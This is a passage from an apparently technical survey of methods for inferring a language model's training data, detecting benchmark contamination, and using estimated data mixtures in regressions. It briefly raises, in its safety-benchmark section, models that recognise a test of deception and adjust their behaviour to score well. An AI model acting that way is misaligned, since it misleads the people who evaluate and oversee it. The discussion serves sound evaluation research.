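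Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this last problem with Harry Potter. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, she could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often flag unseen texts that closely resemble training texts, and pointed out that an accused developer could use this in court.

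These objections are convincing as far as proof is concerned, but some kinds of evidence avoid them. One kind comes from random strings planted before publication. A publisher picks a string at random from a list of $n$ possibilities, hides it in a web page, and later ranks all $n$ by the model's loss. If the page was not in the training data, the planted string is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being among the top $k$ is at most $k/n$. Counting a rank in the top 10 of 1,000 as evidence of use therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and the test doesn't require comparable articles. Because the string is meaningless, other websites have no reason to discuss it. However, this method can't be used for text that is already public, and a developer who keeps only the visible text of a page may remove the string by accident.

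Watermarks work in a similar way. The publisher uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text and later checks whether the model favours them too. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, this can work when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark, but any one publisher is likely to contribute far less than that to a pretraining corpus.

Verbatim extraction works for text that is already public. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. That number is enormous for a 50-token passage of ordinary prose, but much smaller if the passage continues a list of numbers or already appears in the prompt.

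Extracting a text from a model is good evidence that it was in the training data, but failing to extract it is almost no evidence that it wasn't. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with 90% probability would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Extraction also doesn't identify the source, because a model that reproduces a newspaper article may have learned it from another website that copied it.

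### From flagged documents to a share

Someone who wants to know what share of a dataset a developer used can tolerate a high false-positive rate, provided that the rate is known. If a test flags some fraction of the candidate documents, part of that fraction consists of correctly flagged training texts and part of false alarms:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{share used} \times \text{true-positive rate} + (1 - \text{share used}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

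Rearranging gives

$$\text{share used} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

This is the two-category version of the correction that LLMSurgeon applies to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a test flags 19% of the candidates and has a false-positive rate of 15% and a true-positive rate of 35%. The estimated share is then 0.04/0.20, or 20%. If the false-positive rate is really 17%, the share is 0.02/0.18, or 11%, and if it is 19%, the share is zero. So a two-point error in the false-positive rate, which slightly mismatched texts could easily cause, nearly halves the estimate.

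Those rates are about as good as an outsider can expect. They correspond to an AUC of 0.68, the best average in OLMo-Detect, if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 unseen texts, random variation gives the 20% estimate a standard error of nearly eight percentage points, even if the true-positive rate is known exactly.

The true-positive rate usually isn't known, because measuring it requires documents that were certainly in the training data. An outsider could borrow the rate from an open-corpus model, but it depends on model size, repetition and the kind of text. In the example, if the rate were 25% instead of 35%, the estimated share would double to 40%. Setting the rate to 100%, its highest possible value, is safer because it turns the formula into a lower bound. The developer in the example then used at least 0.04/0.85,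 or about 5%, of the documents. This bound is much more trustworthy if the publisher planted a separate random string in each document, because the false-positive rate then has a known limit.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of candidate texts used in training without knowing the true-positive rate. The method ranks each candidate's score among the scores of texts known to be unseen. An unseen candidate is equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking, so if all 1,000 candidates were unseen, about 100 would land in the tenth that looks least like training text. If only 80 do, at most about 800 candidates are unseen, and the developer used at least about 20%. Liu and colleagues improve on this count by estimating how densely the candidates cluster at the very end of the ranking.

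The simple count gives far too low an estimate when the score is weak. At an AUC of 0.6, again assuming normal distributions, a training text still has about a 5% chance of falling in the last tenth. If the true share were 20%, the last tenth would then contain 90 candidates instead of 80, and the estimate would be 10%. Liu and colleagues have another formula, based on average scores, for when some training documents are known. If the score is 1 for a flagged document and 0 for any other, this formula becomes the flag-rate correction above.

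They use the estimated share to list documents that were probably in the training data, while limiting the expected fraction of wrong entries. On WikiMIA, with that fraction limited to 10%, the lists contained only 0.5% to 6% of the training texts, depending on the model and the score. The guarantee also assumes that unseen candidates resemble the texts used for comparison. This is easy to arrange on a benchmark, but in a real dispute the unseen candidates may be years older than any text known to be unseen.

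Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic texts instead of searching for comparable ones in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They tested this on image generators, so it is unclear whether it would work for language models. Synthetic text often has a recognisable style and may be unusually easy for a model to predict, which would bring back the mismatch.

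Even a perfect estimate of this kind is a share of the candidate documents and not of the training mixture. If the candidates contain $D$ tokens, the developer used a share $u$ of them for $e$ passes each, and the whole mixture has $T$ tokens, then their share of the mixture is

$$s = \frac{u\,e\,D}{T}$$

A newspaper archive might hold 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If a developer used 20% of them once in a mixture of 10 trillion tokens, those articles would make up 0.0002% of the mixture. For a public web dataset of 1 trillion tokens, the same 20% would make up 2%. The formula treats $u$ as a share of tokens, but the tests count documents. The two shares can differ if the developer kept mostly the longer documents, or if the test detects long documents more easily, as Hayes and colleagues found.

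## Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

Developers rarely report how much their training data overlaps with benchmarks, so outsiders need to test for it. None of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for reporting this overlap. Benchmarks are easier to test for than most datasets because their items are public and have a published order, and anyone can write new items of the same kind. But many benchmarks contain only about a thousand short questions, and their content can reach a model in forms that a search for the original wording would miss.

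### Kinds of contamination

| What the training data contained | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim items | A copy of the test file from a code-sharing site | N-gram search, planted markers, completion, the order test, new items |
| Paraphrases or translations | A maths question reworded or put into Arabic | Search by meaning in an open corpus, new items |
| Answers without the questions | The bug fix that a coding task asks for | Search for the answers, asking the model to recall them |
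| Similar tasks | Thousands of generated school maths problems | Altered versions of the items |

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. Keeping the test items secret only prevents copies, paraphrases and translations from leaking. For example, a private medical benchmark written from published case reports is contaminated as soon as it exists, because the reports are already on the web. The scheme also covers answers that a model finds during the test, such as by searching the web. These answers raise the score but provide no evidence about the training data.

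### Searching an open corpus

If the corpus is public, an outsider can search it for the benchmark's items. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, an index that finds word sequences of any length in a very large corpus, to check texts for overlap with OLMo 2's training data. A 45-word question contains 33 sequences of 13 words. If seven of them occur in the corpus, the overlap is 21%, just above the 20% limit they set for counting a text as unseen. Under the 80% limit of the older MIMIR benchmark, the same question would count as unseen.

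Overlap can also be misleading. Reading-comprehension benchmarks quote Wikipedia, so their passages turn up in almost any corpus even if the questions don't. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a developer's check that reduces this problem by scoring question and answer together and giving rare five-word sequences more weight. For the fine-tuning data, the developer compared sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and counted a match only if both texts had the same meaning and asked for the same thing.

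A search by meaning is necessary because the simpler search misses reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level, and n-gram filters did not catch the rephrasings. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), which examines the problem in Arabic, similarly argues for tests that don't depend on exact wording.

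### Planted markers

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a unique "canary" string in its files so that developers can filter them out. If a model can complete the string, its training data contained some document with the canary, though possibly only a page that discusses it. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on unmarked copies that remained after the developer removed the marked files. Few benchmarks have a canary, and ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU are among those without one.

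Cheng, Wang and colleagues, in *DyePack*, plant whole items instead. Each has a recognisable pattern and a target answer drawn at random, so only a model that trained on the test set should link the two. Suppose a benchmark has six patterns, each with a target drawn from ten possible answers. A clean model's usual answer to a pattern matches the target one time in ten, and the chance of at least four matches is

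$$\binom{6}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)^2 + \binom{6}{5}(0.1)^5(0.9) + (0.1)^6 \approx 0.0013$$

This test needs only the model's answers and has a known false-positive rate. But like random strings planted in web pages, it can't be used on benchmarks that are already public.

### Completing a truncated item

The simplest test for an existing benchmark is to give the model the first part of an item and see whether it produces the rest. *Uncovering the Tells* gave 11 base models 50-token openings and measured how far each continuation matched the original before its first error. The AUC for separating seen datasets from unseen ones was 0.73, but only 0.53 and 0.54 for the two OLMo models. Models seldom reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data. The highest scores came from repetitive text such as code.

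The paper's own method asks for single tokens:

1. Give the model the beginning of an item and record its prediction for the next token.
2. Put excerpts from three similar items from the same dataset in front and ask again.
3. Count how often the added text corrects a wrong prediction and how often it spoils a right one.

Adding examples usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, but it can interfere with text the model has memorised. In one patent description from Pythia's training data, the added examples corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, so 85% of the changes were for the worse. In a newer patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, so only 9% were for the worse. With 16 positions in each of 100 items, the test takes 3,200 queries and has an AUC of 0.95. Some of that performance may reflect differences in the text, since all the unseen datasets are newer than the training data.

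The method didn't work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and gave the correct token at about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate older datasets from ones published in 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of the five models, probably because strong models predict MMLU well with or without the examples.

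*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC, a version of this idea that uses token probabilities, and two forms of dataset inference. On benchmark-sized samples from the Pile, CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, although Pythia had trained on only half of them. Ordinary dataset inference got 28 right because it had comparable unseen text. A version that generates its own comparison text got 12 right. Across 335 tests on 25 models, including tests with real benchmarks and fine-tuned models, the three methods were right 201 times, or 60%.

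### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a test that doesn't need comparison text. If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order. The outsider computes the log-probability of the whole file in that order and in $m$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are more likely than the published one, the p-value is

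$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, then $p = (0+1)/(99+1) = 0.01$. For an unseen file, the published order has an equal chance of taking any of the 100 ranks, so it ranks first one time in 100. If three shuffles had a higher probability than the published order, $p$ would be 0.04.

With $m$ shuffles, the p-value can't go below $1/(m+1)$, so strong evidence requires many shuffles. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) sets its threshold at 0.0013, which corresponds to about 770 shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid the limit by splitting the file into groups of neighbouring items. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the real order, then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero.

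The contamination test was tried on a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data included ten test sets. It missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, some with p-values too small for the software to represent. In further runs, the test became reliable once a set appeared about four times.

A failure to reject is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is clean. Suppose the test has a false-positive rate of 5% and detects 10% of benchmarks that appeared once. Someone who thought contamination was 50% likely before a negative result should still think it 49% likely afterwards:

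$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.49$$

The test also cannot detect paraphrases, source documents, or items that appeared in the training data individually or in a different order. A negative result is mainly evidence that the training data did not contain many verbatim copies of the file.

A positive result is evidence of contamination only if the benchmark's published order is arbitrary. If the questions are numbered or duplicates appear next to each other, even a model that never saw the benchmark would assign that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test was positive on them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers. Across four general models and eight benchmarks, their clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the ARC-Easy science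 questions. With about 30 tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they treat it as borderline. The test also requires the model's probabilities for text the user supplies, which most closed models don't provide.

### New items and repeated answers

Comparing scores on old and new items works with any model that can be run on the test. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 new maths problems written to match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Braun (2026) recounts in *Excess Separability* that some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the most capable families showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

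A small gap between a model's scores on old and new problems is hard to interpret. At 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 1,000 new ones has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a 3-point gap could be chance. The new problems may also be harder in a way their writers didn't control for. Testing a model known not to have trained on the benchmark can help estimate this effect. If a suspect model scores 85% on old problems and 79% on new ones, and the uncontaminated model scores 62% and 60%, the difference in difficulty probably accounts for about 2 of the 6 points.

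Closely matched items can't reveal training on similar tasks, because such training helps with both old and new items. To detect it, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, and choosing the changes before seeing any scores. A large drop in score suggests the model learned a template.

Another method measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. CDD, a detector from 2024, samples several answers and computes the average number of token changes needed to turn one into another. Nearly identical answers suggest memorisation, but a model may also repeat itself because the question is easy or because reinforcement learning has made all its answers more uniform.

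### Probes of internal activations

An outsider who has a model's weights can look inside it for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier used to separate benchmark items from reference items based on the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). An earlier probe had an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on models whose training data researchers had deliberately mixed with one or two copies of a benchmark. WikiMIA's two groups differ in date, and a probe can exploit any difference between groups, so the higher score may reflect dates rather than training exposure.

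Braun's August 2026 study tries to measure "excess separability", meaning separation beyond what the texts themselves explain. Simulated data with no contamination showed how easily this goes wrong:

| Choice in the analysis | False positives (target 5%) | Braun's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses text features | 3% to 99%, depending on the number of features | Compare how accuracy changes from layer to layer |
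| Assume that clean text gives equal accuracy at every layer | Up to 72% | Measure a baseline by splitting the unseen reference items into two groups |
| Use half as many items for the baseline | 22% | Collect twice as many reference items as benchmark items |

The probe also uses only activations from the question, because activations computed after the answer could reflect the model's estimate of whether the answer is correct. To get a p-value, Braun repeatedly shuffles the labels and refits the probe.

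On WikiMIA, a text classifier was 86% accurate without using the model's computations, so the procedure was inconclusive. On four comparisons of training and held-out text from the Pile, that classifier performed at chance, and the probe detected nothing either. The last test used Oren and colleagues' contaminated models, which had been trained on half of a set of PIQA questions, repeated 7 or 50 times. One of four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the model trained on 7 copies rather than the one trained on 50. The baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results. After Braun allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745, so no comparison detected contamination.

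The order test had detected the 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value of practically zero, so the probe missed contamination that was certainly there. A different probe might still find an internal sign of familiarity in models.

### Contamination in reinforcement learning

Most detectors look for the higher probability that pretraining gives to the training text. Reinforcement learning on maths or code rewards a correct final answer, however the model reaches it, so a benchmark question used at this stage may leave little trace in the probability of its text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that existing detectors, including CDD, performed close to chance on contamination from this stage.

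Their alternative, Self-Critique, tests whether the model is stuck on one line of reasoning:

1. Have the model answer the question, always choosing its most likely token, and record its uncertainty (entropy) at each token.
2. Show it that answer and ask for a different solution, again recording the uncertainty.
3. Compare the two sequences by cosine similarity, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer.

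For example, a similarity of 0.9 between answers of 400 and 500 tokens gives a score of 0.72. High scores suggest that the model trained on the question.

To test this, Tao and colleagues added half of the problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, to a larger reinforcement learning dataset. For artificial logic puzzles, they trained on existing sets and generated new puzzles as the unseen group. They report AUC gains of up to 30%. But each year of AIME has only 30 problems. With 15 seen and 15 unseen, the AUC of a test no better than chance would have a standard error of 0.11. The logic puzzles are better evidence because researchers can generate as many as they need.

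*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to detect contamination. It reports that contaminated questions make activations more sensitive to small changes in the input and more concentrated in a few directions, and that combining these signs across layers works better than detectors that use only outputs. Given Braun's results, it would be wise to test such a detector on closely matched questions before using it on an unknown model.

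### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real bug report from an open-source Python project, with hidden tests that check the model's fix. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

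OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the bug report. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the Django web framework introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the correct fix, so in the cases labelled as strong contamination, a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away. OpenAI says that all three models reproduced fixes or task details, but its published examples vary in strength:

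- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned a close version of the bug report and the exact change to the code. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the task or the original fix.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact fix, but the printed answer puts the correct condition in the wrong place in the function, and the hint had already described what the fix should do.
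- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of the project.

OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of flawed tasks as well as contamination. It reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The two problems are related, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that requires details missing from the task. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

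OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, a problem unrelated to contamination.

### How much exposure raises a score

Detecting a benchmark in the training data doesn't reveal how much it helped. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without exposure, $c$ the share of items it saw, and $e$ the share of those it would otherwise have missed but now gets right. If the exposed items are as hard as the rest and exposure never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the score rises by

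$$c\,(1-a)\,e$$

Suppose a model saw half the items and $e$ is 0.4. If its accuracy without exposure would be 50%, exposure raises its score by 10 points. If it would be 95%, the score rises by only 1 point, because the model would have got most of the items right anyway. A model can also memorise a question without its answer, or memorise both and not use them.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how exposure to a benchmark's answers affects accuracy. Each of its 2,048 coding tasks had four possible answers, and nothing in the task indicated which was correct. For each model and coding language, Singh trained one add-on module on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, so every task had a result with and without exposure. Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, as expected from guessing.

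Exposure to the tasks raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. The gain was about the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names and structure changed. Rewording alone therefore doesn't remove the benefit of exposure, so comparing old items with light rewrites would underestimate that benefit.

These gains are small given that the modules saw each answer 64 times. If every task was either fully learned or still a guess, the gain corresponds to learning 4% to 14% of the answers. Singh ran the modules at 28% to 44% of full strength, which probably reduced the effect. The figures therefore can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. For a real model, the gap between old and matched new items remains the most direct estimate.

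### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark might contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, or attacks that a filter should block. Developers have good reason to train on published examples of both, but a high score may then show only that the model handles those examples.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small classifier that screens prompts for attacks. The classifier had a perfect F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, its F1 score was zero, so it flagged none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. But JailbreakBench consists largely of plain requests, and a filter built to catch hidden instructions could miss harmful requests simply because they are plain. The result is also for a classifier, not a chat model.

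For a chat model, the most useful test is to write new requests similar to the benchmark's and compare refusal rates on the two sets. If a model refuses 98% of 200 published requests and 92% of 200 new ones, the gap is 6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Completion tests are less useful for harmful requests, since a model may refuse to continue a prompt it has memorised.

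A model's training data may describe a test without containing its prompts. For example, papers and news articles describe scenarios in which researchers give a model an incentive to deceive its operators. An order test or a search for the prompts would miss this exposure. Asking the model to describe the test by name can reveal whether it has learned about the test, but not whether this changes its behaviour. To measure that, an outsider can keep the incentive to deceive, change the setting, names and format, and compare the model's behaviour. Unchanged behaviour would not rule out an effect, because the model may have recognised the new scenario as a test too.

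Angulo and colleagues exclude awareness of being tested from their definition of contamination because it doesn't give the model any answers. On a safety test, though, a model that recognises the test may already be able to predict which behaviour will score well.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends recording how long before a model's training cutoff a benchmark was released. Prompts written after a developer last collected training data can't have been in that data. The date rules out contamination only if it covers post-training too, since a developer may add newly published attacks long after pretraining ends.

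## Using an estimated mixture as an explanatory variable

Researchers who estimate a training mixture usually want to use it to explain something else, such as why some models answer questions about Japan more accurately or produce toxic text more often. They usually use a regression to measure how steeply a model's score rises as a share of its training data grows (the slope). If the share is an estimate, the slope is usually too small and sometimes too large, and errors in the estimates alone can produce a slope where no effect exists. Researchers also have to choose which estimate to use, and for some models the available estimates differ widely.

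### Three descriptions of Llama 1

Llama 1 is a good model for comparing estimates because its tokenizer is public and Meta published the training mixture. The table compares the shares reported in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) with the estimate Hayase and colleagues made from the tokenizer's merge list and the estimates Luo and colleagues made from generated text. All figures are percentages.

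| Kind of text | Published | Tokenizer | Generated text, 7B model | Generated text, 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82.0 | 11.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Code | 4.5 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 (20 languages) | 6.7 (English only) | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Academic papers | 2.5 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0 | No category | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other languages | Under Wikipedia | 31.7 | No category | No category |
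| **Overlap with published** | | **27** | **95** | **94** |

Estimation error can't explain why the tokenizer column differs so much from the published mixture. The 71-point gap for web pages is far larger than the errors in the method's tests, and mistaking web pages for books wouldn't change the total for English prose, which is 49% in the estimate and at least 90% in the published mixture. The estimated share of other languages is also far too high. Meta filtered its web text to English and names only Wikipedia as covering other languages. If all the non-English text came from Wikipedia, then Wikipedia made up about 38% of the tokenizer's text. Touvron and colleagues don't say what they trained the tokenizer on, but Hayase and colleagues suspect it was a separate dataset, and these figures fit that. The estimate may therefore be fairly accurate for the tokenizer's training text but not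 for the model's.

The estimates from generated text come close to the published mixture because the model was trained on that mixture. But most of the 95% comes from estimating the web share correctly. The estimate for academic papers is almost zero, and the estimate for code on the smaller model is nearly double the published share.

Even the published figures are only one of two possible sets, because a source's share of the data on disk can differ from its share of the sampled text. Books are 85 GB of about 4,750 GB on disk, or 1.8%, but they make up 4.5% of the sampled text because Meta trained on them 2.2 times on average. Code falls from 6.9% on disk to 4.5% of the sampled text because Meta used only about two thirds of it.

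For most questions about what a model knows or does, the published shares of the sampled text are the right variable, since they count repetition. If the developer published nothing, an estimate from text generated by the base model is the best substitute, at least for broad categories. The tokenizer estimate suits questions about the tokenizer, such as why some languages need more tokens. Averaging the three would be a mistake, because the result for books, about 11%, doesn't describe any text that Meta is likely to have used.

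### How random error shrinks an effect

Suppose a model's score $y$ depends on the true share $x$ of some kind of text, so that $y = a + bx + e$, where $e$ stands for everything else that affects the score. The researcher only has an estimate, $w = x + u$. If the error $u$ is unrelated to both $x$ and $e$, the slope from a regression of $y$ on $w$ will on average be close to

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(w,y)}{\mathrm{var}(w)} = b\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2} = b\lambda$$

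This shrinking is called attenuation, and $\lambda$ is the reliability of the estimate. It happens because part of the spread in the estimated shares is error, which is uncorrelated with the scores.

For example, if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the true code shares of a group of models and 8 for the errors, then $\lambda = 100/164 = 0.61$. If each extra point of code raised the score by 0.5, the estimated slope would be about 0.3.

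Adding another explanatory variable makes this worse. Suppose model size explains 36% of the variance in the estimated code shares. Random errors have nothing to do with size, so everything that size explains comes out of the true part. Of the total variance of 164, size accounts for 59 and leaves 105. The error still accounts for 64 of that, so only 41 is real variation in code. The reliability falls to $41/105 = 0.39$. In general, if the other variables explain a fraction $R^2$ of the variance in $w$,

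$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda - R^2}{1-R^2} = \frac{0.61-0.36}{1-0.36} = 0.39$$

The slope of 0.5 is now estimated as 0.2, and part of the missing effect is attributed to size. If larger models tend to be trained on more code, the study will understate the effect of code and overstate the effect of size. Researchers are right to control for size, but each such control makes an unreliable estimate less useful.

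Reliability also depends on which models are in the study. With the same errors but a true standard deviation of only 4 points, $\lambda$ is 0.20. A spread this small is plausible for general-purpose models, whose mixtures tend to be alike. Low reliability also makes weak effects harder to detect. At a reliability of 0.61, a study needs about 1.6 times as many models to detect the same effect as it would with error-free estimates, so a null result may be due to a poor estimate of the mixture.

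### How reliable the estimates are

The accuracy figures in earlier sections mostly don't give $\lambda$. Overlap accuracy compares the domains within one model, whereas a regression compares different models on one domain. An estimate can do well on the first and badly on the second, as Luo and colleagues' results for three OLMo models show. Each cell gives the true share, then the estimate, in percent:

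| Domain | OLMo-1B | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1, 84.0 | 95.5, 85.0 | 76.9, 75.4 |
| Code | 13.4, 12.9 | 2.1, 7.1 | 7.1, 12.4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10, 2.0 | 0.10, 2.8 | 0.04, 8.3 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 2.9 | 2.6, 0.4 |

The overlap is between 86% and 94% for all three models. The estimates rank the models correctly for web pages and code, but they reverse the order for Stack Exchange, and the model with the least Wikipedia text has the highest Wikipedia estimate. A regression on the estimates for either of these small domains could easily find an effect with the wrong sign. Some of the true figures for small domains are only approximate, but that doesn't make the estimates more usable.

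Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, come closer to measuring reliability. They used features of generated text, along with documented ones, to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open base models. For each model they generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from a start token and had GPT-4o-mini sort them into domains. They then checked the resulting shares against the training data of models whose corpora are public. If the errors are random, $\lambda$ is the square of the correlation between estimated and true shares:

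| Domain | Correlation | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Reference works | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Academic text | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Code | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Books | 0.37 | 0.14 |

By these figures, a regression on estimated book shares would show about a seventh of the real effect, but the figures are probably too optimistic. The reported p-values imply that the check covered about 28 models, but these were trained on only three corpora. Each domain's correlation therefore rests on only three true values, and one unusual corpus could produce most of it. The researchers also used the same classifier on the corpora and on the generated text. If it tends to label forum posts as reference works, it will do so in both and make them agree more than they should.

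### Errors that are not random

The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the estimate are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails if both the estimate and the outcome come from the same model's output. Post-training can change both how a chat model writes and how it scores on a safety test. For example, training a model to give careful, encyclopedic answers could raise its truthfulness score and also lead a classifier to label more of its output as Wikipedia. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when people report both their habits and their health on one questionnaire. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this among the exceptions to the rule that measurement error shrinks an estimated effect.

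With such a link, the slope becomes

$$\frac{b\,\sigma_x^2 + \mathrm{cov}(u,e)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are still 10 and 8, but the training data has no effect ($b = 0$). If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the estimation error, the covariance is 40 and the slope is $40/164 = 0.24$. Two models whose estimates differ by 20 points would then differ by about 5 points in their scores, for reasons unrelated to the training data. The best protection against this is to estimate the share from the base model and measure the outcome on the chat model.

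The size of the error can also depend on who made the model. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this differential error. If companies that do more safety training also distort their models' output more, the estimates for their models will be worse, and comparisons with other developers' models will partly reflect this difference in error.

Estimates for models from one developer, or trained on one dataset, tend to share the same errors. Luo and colleagues' Common Crawl estimates for the three models trained on the Pile are 20 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 points around that average. Including more models trained on the Pile would average out the variation but not the shared 20-point error. The true share is the same for all three models, so in a regression on them alone, all the variation in the explanatory variable would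 be error.

Related models also make a sample look larger than it is. With $n$ models in groups of $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between models in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8, a sample of five models from each of six developers provides about as much information as seven independent models. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 92 models are versions of Pythia, all trained on the Pile or a deduplicated copy of it. Models from the same period also resemble each other. Developers have changed their data, architectures and safety training over the same few years, so the estimated slope for the share of code in the training data may partly reflect a model's release date.

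Even shares estimated without error are difficult to use as explanatory variables. They must add up to 100%, so a higher share of code always means a lower share of something else. Suppose one developer trains a model on 800 billion tokens of web text, 100 billion of code and 100 billion of books, and another uses the same code and books with 1,800 billion tokens of web text. The code share is 10% for the first model and 5% for the second, although both were trained on the same code. A regression also can't include all the shares at once, because the last one follows from the others.

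The usual solution is to use the logarithm of the ratio between two shares, such as $\log(\text{code}/\text{books})$, which is zero for both developers in the example. Its coefficient explicitly describes more code relative to books. But log ratios magnify errors in small shares. On Llama 1, the estimate for academic papers is only 2.4 percentage points too low, but it is too low by a factor of about 36, and the logarithm depends on the factor. An estimate of zero has no logarithm. Merging small categories before taking ratios is therefore better, even though it loses detail.

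### Common Crawl shares

Common Crawl's language shares can't replace a model's undisclosed ones as an explanatory variable, even though most developers use Common Crawl and its statistics are public. The shares are the same for every model, so they can't explain why one model does better than another. In Takase and Honda's sample of Common Crawl, 4.2% of the documents are Japanese. If a researcher enters 4.2% for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and LLM-jp-3, the variable has no variance and the regression slope is undefined. Takase and Honda's estimates of the Japanese share for these models range from 0.4% to 36.4%.

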